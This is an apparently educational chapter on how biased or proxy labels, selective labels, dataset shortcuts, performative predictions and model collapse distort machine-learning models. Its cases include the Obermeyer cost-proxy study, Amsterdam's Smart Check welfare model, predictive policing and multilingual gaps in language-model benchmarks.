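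Wrong labels usually did more harm than people missing from the training data. The size of the effect depended on how easily a model could infer group membership from the other inputs. A classifier could tell men's chest X-rays from women's with an AUROC of 0.998, but in the employment data the AUROC for predicting race was only 0.68. When a model can't tell the groups apart, wrong labels lower its detection rate for both, so the gap between them stays small.

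Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that leaving a group out may be better than including it with 20% of its positives mislabelled. The evidence is weak. Leaving the group out did better in six of the eight comparisons, but the difference exceeds its standard deviation only for unmarried people. The "unaltered" test labels also contain any errors that were in the original datasets.

### Equal illness and half the spending

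A proxy label can produce systematic error even if every record is accurate. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people and are equally ill. A health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition in group A but $1,000 in group B, whose members live farther from clinics and see doctors less often.

| Chronic conditions | People in each group | Cost per person, group A | Cost per person, group B |
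|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| 4 | 200 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | 300 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| 0 | 400 | $0 | $0 |

The health system has 300 places in a programme for its sickest patients and gives them to the people with the highest predicted costs. Even if the model predicts every cost exactly, all 300 places go to group A. The 100 people in group B with six conditions get no places, although they are sicker than two-thirds of the people who get in. Choosing by number of conditions would give each group about 150 places.

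The predictions match everyone's actual costs, so only comparing them with how ill people are would reveal the fault. Among people with a predicted cost of $4,000, those in group A have two conditions and those in group B have four.

### Health cost as a proxy for illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this pattern in commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The software does not use race. It predicts each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

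The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year than those of White patients with the same number of conditions.

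The number of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also examined blood tests and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the true difference in illness is larger than 26.3%.

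To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, so a real model with a better label would probably change the list less.

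They also trained three new models that differed only in their label. The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

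Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. A developer who judged the models by how well they identified high-cost patients would still have chosen the one trained on the original label.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, when an index combining predicted health and predicted cost replaced cost, with the patients, inputs and training method unchanged.

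Doctors' reviews corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Enrolling people at random within each score level would have given 18.3%, and enrolling those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%.

There was some reason to use cost as the label. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme partly aims to save money, but it does so mainly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable cost is a better target. Adebamowo (2026) argues in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that cost would have passed a conventional check of construct validity because it reliably measures how much care people use. That is true only if the stated aim is to predict use, and cost fails the check if the aim is to find people who need care.

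*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) re-analyzed the cost label and found a second fault, which an audit of race alone would have missed. The model trained on cost overestimated women's number of conditions by 0.73 more than men's, and the model trained on health did not. Training on health instead of cost also narrowed the racial gap by 0.47 conditions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing possible labels before choosing one. It reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased label in the cost case.

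### Outcomes hidden by earlier decisions

Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released, so data on reoffending before trial cover only the defendants whom judges released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain such selective labels, which exist for only some cases because of an earlier decision. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from lending, hiring, child welfare, content moderation and wildlife conservation. A dataset may include every defendant in a country even though its labelled part represents only those who were released.

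Suppose 100 defendants have identical court records. Half have family in the courtroom, which the judge can see but the data don't record. Of these 50, 10% would reoffend if released, compared with 50% of the others. The judge releases the 50 with family present, and five reoffend. A model trained on these outcomes will predict a 10% risk for everyone with this record. The prediction will also look accurate on held-out data, which likewise include outcomes only for defendants the judge released. If the court then followed the model and released all 100, 30 would reoffend instead of the predicted 10.

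Without further assumptions, the data show only that between 5 and 55 of the 100 would reoffend, since anywhere from none to all of the 50 in jail might do so. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that two assumptions allow a more exact answer. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, release must be unrelated to the outcome, and every type of defendant must have had some chance of release.

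The second assumption often fails even if the data contain everything the judge saw, because judges may always detain people with a certain record, which leaves no outcomes for that group to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections for biased samples often can't solve this problem. They propose using the consistency of experts' decisions to infer some of the missing outcomes, which helps only if the experts agree because they are right.

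A related problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises because doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already seem ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which deals with predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, cites evidence that testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can badly misstate its performance on the patients it will be used on.

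Some databases make this worse by recording untested patients as healthy. Adebamowo points out that a negative label may mean only that nobody tested the patient. If doctors test 80% of ill patients in one group and 40% in another equally ill group, the disease will look half as common in the second. A model that influences who gets tested also influences its own future labels, which can start a feedback loop.

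### Instruments that err more for one group

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of oxygen in arterial blood taken at about the same time. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the blood test showed less than 88% in about 12% of the measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from White patients. Detecting this error required a more accurate measurement from the same patients, because more oximeter readings alone would not have revealed it.

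These readings end up in the electronic health records that developers use to train models, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* (2026) reports that the problem has led regulators to reconsider the devices.

The harm to a model depends on whether the faulty reading is an input or the label. If a model uses oximeter readings to predict the result of a blood test, it can learn from the labels that a reading of 93% is more dangerous for some patients than for others, provided its other inputs identify those patients. If they don't, it will underestimate the risk for Black patients and overestimate it for White patients. But if the label is itself an oximeter reading, such as "below 90% in the next hour", patients whose low oxygen the device missed count as healthy in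 both the training and test data, and no analysis of those data can find them.

An accurate record can also mean different things for different groups. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) found that a language model rated emergency cases as more severe when patients arrived by ambulance. White patients were more likely to arrive that way than Black patients with equally urgent conditions, so the model may give White patients priority without medical reason.

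Formulas and human graders can also produce biased measurements. British laboratories used to adjust estimates of kidney function for ethnicity. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) explains that this adjustment may affect who qualifies for specialist care or a transplant. Adebamowo describes a study in which Pierson and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. The model's severity scores captured substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than the standard grades did. The X-rays apparently showed some causes of that pain that the grading scale missed.

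### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The start-up that compared blood from sick older men with blood from healthy students gave its model several shortcuts, including age and diet. Pooling data from different hospitals can create a less obvious shortcut.

Suppose a developer combines 1,000 chest X-rays from an emergency hospital, where 30% show pneumonia, with 1,000 from a clinic, where 2% do. A model detects only where each image came from, and gives every hospital image the same score, which is higher than the score it gives every clinic image. Of the 320 pneumonia cases, 300 (94%) are from the hospital. Of the 1,680 healthy cases, 980 (58%) are from the clinic. The model therefore ranks a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one in 0.94 × 0.58, or 55%, of pairs. In another 43%, both images come from the same place and their scores tie, which counts as half. The model's AUROC is 0.55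 + 0.43/2, or about 0.76.

The model's AUROC is 0.5 within each institution, which is no better than chance. The model is therefore useless even if the developer deploys it at the same two institutions with the same mix of patients. P then equals Q and the pooled score stays the same, but the model can't help a doctor at the clinic tell which of the clinic's own patients have pneumonia.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found signs of collection bias in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

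A lower score at a new hospital can have many causes, so the researchers also tested for the shortcut directly. They trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. They then ranked the pooled images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUROC of 0.861. These tests show that the original network could have used the shortcut to raise its score, but they don't measure how much of its score came from it.

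### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting can remove a known shortcut. In the example of the hospital and the clinic, the developer wants an image's origin to carry no information about whether it shows pneumonia. The weight for each combination of group g and label y is

w(g, y) = p(g) p(y) / p(g, y)

Since 16% of all the images show pneumonia, each pneumonia image gets a weight of 0.16/0.30, or 0.53, if it is from the hospital, and 0.16/0.02, or 8, if it is from the clinic. The weighted pneumonia rate is then 16% in both places. One drawback is that the 20 pneumonia images from the clinic carry half the total weight of the pneumonia cases. The method also requires someone to have noticed the shortcut and recorded it.

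Under the two assumptions about release, weights can correct selective labels by counting each labelled case in inverse proportion to its chance of getting a label. Weights can also partly correct for missed diagnoses if the developer knows from another source how many diagnoses were missed in each group. Giving more weight to the diagnosed patients in group B restores that group's correct disease rate, but if doctors always miss one kind of patient, those patients are still labelled healthy in the weighted data.

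Such weights cannot correct a biased proxy label if the model can distinguish the groups. In the example of unequal spending, even if the developer counted everyone in group B ten times, a person in that group with four conditions would still have a recorded cost of $4,000, and the model would still predict that amount.

Weighting the data to remove the association between group and label is right only if the association is false. If pneumonia really is more common among one group of patients, making the rates equal introduces an error. When the labels are in doubt, the data can't show whether the association is real. The city of Amsterdam faced this difficulty when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications.

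### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. The national government had recently used an algorithm in wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the city wanted to show that it could do better. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis.

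The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and this data had two of the problems described above. It included outcomes only for people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, and the label, "investigation-worthy", depended on staff judgments that the city admitted were subjective. More than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

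Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of fairness for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The figures imply that the labels marked about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants as worth investigating. When those rates differ, reducing one kind of unfairness tends to increase another. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would fall evenly on both groups.

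In a trial on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, the model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as others. The city responded by weighting cases, as in the X-ray example. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and among the rest it did the reverse. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared, but the gap between parents and other people grew. The city wrote in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing procedure did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

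The city then ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications with real problems.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The excess of flags is easier to explain, because investigation-worthy cases were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, a higher threshold could have fixed the excess. The reversal may have occurred because the weights balanced the labels among people whom caseworkers had already investigated, which did not guarantee the same balance among all applicants. It may also have been partly due to chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the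 men, a relative difference of at least 22% between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in six.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later told the council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating, but he and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

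In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, called for the experiment to end, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also questioned whether a city may judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour at all, an objection that correcting the data would not resolve.

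Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected instead that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers. The city's tests had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

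## When a model's decisions change its own future data

In Amsterdam, caseworkers' choices determined which outcomes the city could use as training data. A deployed model can shape its own future data in the same way. It can also change the outcomes themselves, because people act on its predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their main example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

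When predictions are performative, the deployment distribution Q depends on the model. A developer who notices that p(y|x) has changed may blame outside events and retrain, but the new model will then change Q again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes predictions that become inaccurate because people act on them from predictions that come true because people act on them. Both kinds can mislead a developer who tests or retrains the model on the resulting data.

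### Stable models and good ones

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is evaluated on the data resulting from its own use. Retraining compares all the candidate models on the single distribution that the old model produced. To find the optimal model, a developer would have to evaluate each candidate on the distribution that candidate would produce, but those distributions are usually unknown.

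Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a bank with two equally common kinds of borrower. Suppose that if the bank forecasts a 50% risk for everybody, 70% of the riskier kind default and 30% of the safer kind. Higher forecasts bring higher interest rates, so for the riskier kind

true risk = 0.70 + 0.25 × (forecast − 0.50)

If the bank starts by forecasting that 70% of the riskier borrowers will default, 75% do. It retrains and forecasts 75%, and 76.25% default. After a few more rounds the forecast settles at 76.7%, which matches the outcome, so this model is stable. The model with the lowest mean squared error instead forecasts 90%, and 80% default. The figures for the safer borrowers mirror these. The lowest-error model is miscalibrated, but its error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because exaggerated forecasts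 push outcomes closer to certainty and make them easier to predict. Neither model is good for the riskier borrowers, who would default less often if the bank charged everyone the same rate.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with stronger effects, in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible loss on the data that model produces.

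### When treatment works, the model looks wrong

Suppose a hospital's model assigns a 40% risk of kidney failure to each of 1,000 patients, and doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The treatment halves the risk, so 200 of these patients develop kidney failure instead of 400. The model now appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two.

If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, the model will assign such patients a 20% risk. That is below the threshold, so doctors stop treating them and 400 in every 1,000 develop kidney failure. The next retraining restores the 40% estimate, and the cycle starts again. Retraining never converges here because a small change in the prediction, from just above the threshold to just below it, changes whether doctors treat the patient.

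Retraining can also settle on an undesirable model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and whose doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score might stabilize at 30%, because that score leads to just enough treatment to lower the true risk to 30%. The score is then accurate, but the patient gets milder treatment than the untreated risk would justify.

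In both examples the retrained model estimates risk under current care, which includes doctors' responses to the old model. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know the risk without that treatment. Adding treatment to the model's inputs may help, but hospitals often don't record which treatments a score prompted, and doctors' other reasons for treating people may also be missing from the records.

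Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated the size of the problem by simulating what would have happened if doctors had acted on models' predictions. They used the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, and varied how often doctors complied and how well the treatments worked. They compared the models' specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%.

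- A model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
- A new model of death lost 8% to 15% when its training data came from a period in which doctors were already using a model of acute kidney injury.
- When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

If the first loss is relative, a model that wrongly flagged 200 of every 1,000 survivors would wrongly flag between 272 and 512 after retraining. Developers may find the second result harder to anticipate, because the contamination comes from somebody else's model. Vaid and colleagues used real patient records but simulated the treatments and their effects, so the wide ranges mostly reflect their assumptions about doctors and treatments. They found no way of updating models that worked in every case. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be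 potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they advise developers to simulate each model's updating strategy at every site that will use it, and recommend tracking how and when predictions influence doctors' decisions.

### Predictions that fulfil themselves

A harmful model can look better after deployment than before. The main example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to choose the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit most.

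The table adds invented numbers for 100 patients with each kind of tumour. For AUROC, survivors count as the positive cases.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Six-month survivors, slow-growing | Six-month survivors, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The model causes 20 additional deaths, and its AUROC rises because those deaths are among patients it had already ranked as likely to die. Conversely, if doctors used to treat nobody and now successfully treat the patients at highest risk, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and AUROC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because of the lower score would harm its patients.

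Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where that did not affect the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model that led doctors to stop an ineffective treatment would spare patients the side effects without changing survival.

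These results come from mathematics and numerical experiments, not patients. They assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They therefore show that accuracy can mislead, but not how often it does. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a randomly chosen group of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

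### The cost of leaving some patients unscored

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose retraining the model on a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors give these patients the usual care, so their outcomes are unaffected by the model. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace this group, because doctors may have left them untreated for reasons related to their risk.

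People in the holdout set lose whatever benefit the score brings, but a larger set makes the next model more accurate for everyone else. If N people are eligible and n are held out, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost with a score trained on n people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to ASPRE, a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and retraining every five years. The best holdout set contained about 10,271 of the 400,000 women, or 2.6%. Their figures imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among those women. The estimate relies on published disease rates and synthetic patient data, but a second method that suggested holding out 13,313 women gave almost the same total number of cases.

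Doctors who learn from the scores might start treating unscored patients differently, which would contaminate the holdout set. Assigning whole groups of doctors to work with or without the score would reduce this risk. Some hospitals may refuse to withhold a score from anyone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that scoring everyone also has a drawback, because everyone then gets a less accurate score.

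A developer may first want to know whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before building the model and comparing the results. If the outcome occurs in a fraction a of one group and b of the other, their formula for the number of people needed in each group is

3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

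For risks of 40% and 20%, this is about 40 people per group, but for 40% and 38% it is about 4,600. At these sizes, the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so a test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many people. Random predictions may also be unethical if doctors will act on them.

### Police attention and crime records

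In the hospital example, acting on a prediction made the predicted event rarer, but in policing it can make the event more common in the records, because officers find crimes where they patrol. Selective labels have a similar cause, except that in policing the model's predictions determine where officers look.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse a town with two areas and one officer. Each day the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime if sent to area A and an 11% chance if sent to area B. Software chooses the area at random, in proportion to the crimes recorded there so far. Ideally B would get 52% of the patrols (11/21), but its share eventually approaches 100%. For example, when B has 60% of the records, it gets 60% of the patrols and supplies 62% of the new records (0.6 × 11 / (0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 10)), so its share keeps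 growing. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends on the initial records.

Their solution is to discard each crime the officer finds with a probability equal to that area's share of patrols. If B gets a share p of the patrols, the chance of adding a record is p × 0.11 × (1 − p) for B and (1 − p) × 0.10 × p for A. These are in the ratio 11 to 10, the true ratio of crime rates. But with a 90–10 split of patrols and equal crime rates, the software discards 82% of the records. Adding crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and it may fail if they are stricter in one area.

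Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already studied the loop in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using police data from Oakland, California. Recorded drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-White, low-income areas as elsewhere, although a health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. They ran the police records through a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sells predictive-policing software. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people. When they simulated officers finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it increasingly predicted that crime would be concentrated in those places.

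The arrest records were real, but the local rates of drug use were estimates, and the patrols and extra crimes were simulated. Although PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime, Lum explains in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because surveys provide an independent comparison, and that reports from residents can be biased too.

The observed evidence is more reassuring but doesn't test the feedback loop well. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of target areas drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. Arrests inside the target areas were about twice as common with the algorithm's maps, but recorded crime was also higher in those areas. Arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions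 and lower in the third. The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of map.

This trial compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had their own biases. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car crime, which depend less on patrols than drug arrests do. The algorithm's maps alternated with the analysts', so any distortion that built up in the records could have affected both. PredPol's founders carried out the research (The Markup, 2021).

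In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) found feedback loops in simulations of Baltimore even when police used simple maps of past crime. Over 300 simulated days, predictive software was more accurate than the maps and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city's data.

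Sending some patrols to random areas would provide records that the software had not influenced, but officers would spend those shifts away from known trouble spots. Surveys of residents are also independent of the software, but they cost money and people may not answer honestly.

### Models trained on earlier models' output

Generative models, which produce text, images or other data, can directly affect the data their successors train on. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out that developers collect training data from the web, where synthetic content is increasingly common. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. The models tend to lose rare cases first, and their performance deteriorates until they are useless.

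Rare cases can disappear when models are trained on the output of earlier models, even if each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Suppose one record in a dataset of 1,000 shows a rare disease, and a model trained on that dataset generates 1,000 new records to replace it. The chance that none of the new records shows the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn about the disease from the data. If each new model is trained only on the previous model's records, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 73% after five generations and about 84% after ten.

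Keeping the original records prevents this, since the rare case is then always in the training data. It also limits how far the frequencies drift. When new records replace old ones, every generation adds a sampling error of about the same variance. When they accumulate, the first synthetic batch is half of the data, the second a third and the third a quarter, so the variances they add shrink as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Over infinitely many generations, these sum to only about 0.64 of the variance that a single replacement adds. But accumulation does not correct the errors already made, so the disease's share settles at a random value, as does the split of patrols between two areas with equal crime.

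Research on real generative models broadly agrees. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and reports that several studies have reduced it by accumulating real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for normally distributed data when synthetic data fully replaces real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

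The review also reports that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, which seems to contradict the more optimistic findings. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that researchers have used eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to a rapid and critical decline. Accumulation could prevent a model from declining without limit but still leave it worse than one trained on the same amount of real data.

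The share of real data may also keep falling even if nobody deletes any. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests models in a setting where this share drops from 100% to 15% over six stages of accumulation. As the share falls, the choice of synthetic data matters more. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) combined 32,768 original images with 10,000 synthetic and 10,000 new real ones. A model trained on 40,000 of these images, selected for variety, did better than models trained on a random 40,000 or on the originals alone. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes generating questions automatically and having a strong, verified labeller answer them. The answers add information that the previous model lacked, but each one uses up part of a labelling budget.

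Storing old data is cheap, but a collection that ends in 2022 contains no information about later changes. Developers therefore also need new data from people, with reliable records of which items a model produced. This data becomes harder to find as synthetic content spreads, and paying people to create or check it costs far more than copying text from the web.

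## Whether these concepts apply to large language models

A pneumonia model has an obvious target population, the patients a hospital will X-ray, but a large language model does not. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web (pretraining), and then to give helpful answers (post-training). People use it to write code, summarise court rulings and ask about rashes. Each use has its own deployment distribution Q, so "representative" means little until somebody names a use, such as answering Hindi speakers' questions about this year's tax rules. One can then ask whether the training text covers that use, whether it is recent enough and whether it is systematically wrong.

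### The argument from scale

One can reasonably argue that scale makes these questions obsolete. Reweighting fails when the training data lack a kind of case, but a copy of much of the public web contains examples of almost everything. A linear model of Californian incomes has too few coefficients to fit both the majority and the minority well, whereas a language model has billions. Concept shift often comes from a missing variable, which the user can supply in the prompt, for example by naming the region when asking what people there call a soft drink. If this argument is right, gaps between languages, places and dates should shrink as models grow.

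Translation scores partly fit this prediction. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that average scores for low-resource languages, which have little text online, rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, and that the best recent models reach about 0.74. Scores for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve. But a gap remains. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 out of 100 on high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model on low-resource languages, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 64.4.

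On harder tasks, the gap extends to widely spoken languages. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a test of AI agents from English into ten languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Japanese. The agents carry out requests on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

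| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

Some of the gap comes from bad translations. One task asked for calendar events whose titles begin with "Research", but the Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions mistranslated "titles" as job titles. From a sample of Claude's failures, Caciolai and colleagues attributed about 55% of its gap to the model, 35% to translation and 10% to the automatic grader. Claude's gap was 14 points when each attempt counted separately, so the model's own failures would account for roughly 8 of those points.

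Caciolai and colleagues also compared four sizes of Qwen 3.5 and concluded that the gap between English and other languages does not close with scale. The gap was 8.1 points for the weakest model and 12.7 for the strongest. But the published averages imply that the weakest completed about 18% of tasks in English and 10% in the other languages, compared with about 32% and 19% for the strongest. Performance therefore improved with scale in every group of languages, but success in the other languages rose only slightly relative to English, from about 55% of the English rate to 60%.

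Dialects cause similar losses. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), researchers took questions that GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in other varieties. Singaporean English and African American English lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 to 20 on another. These figures overstate the effect of dialect because some of the original answers were lucky guesses that any rewording could have spoiled. Accuracy also fell on average across the full set of questions, which doesn't have this problem. The models are small and old, but *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that dialect still lowers the performance of email agents on three benchmarks. It used as many dialect features as possible, so everyday messages would probably cause smaller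 losses.

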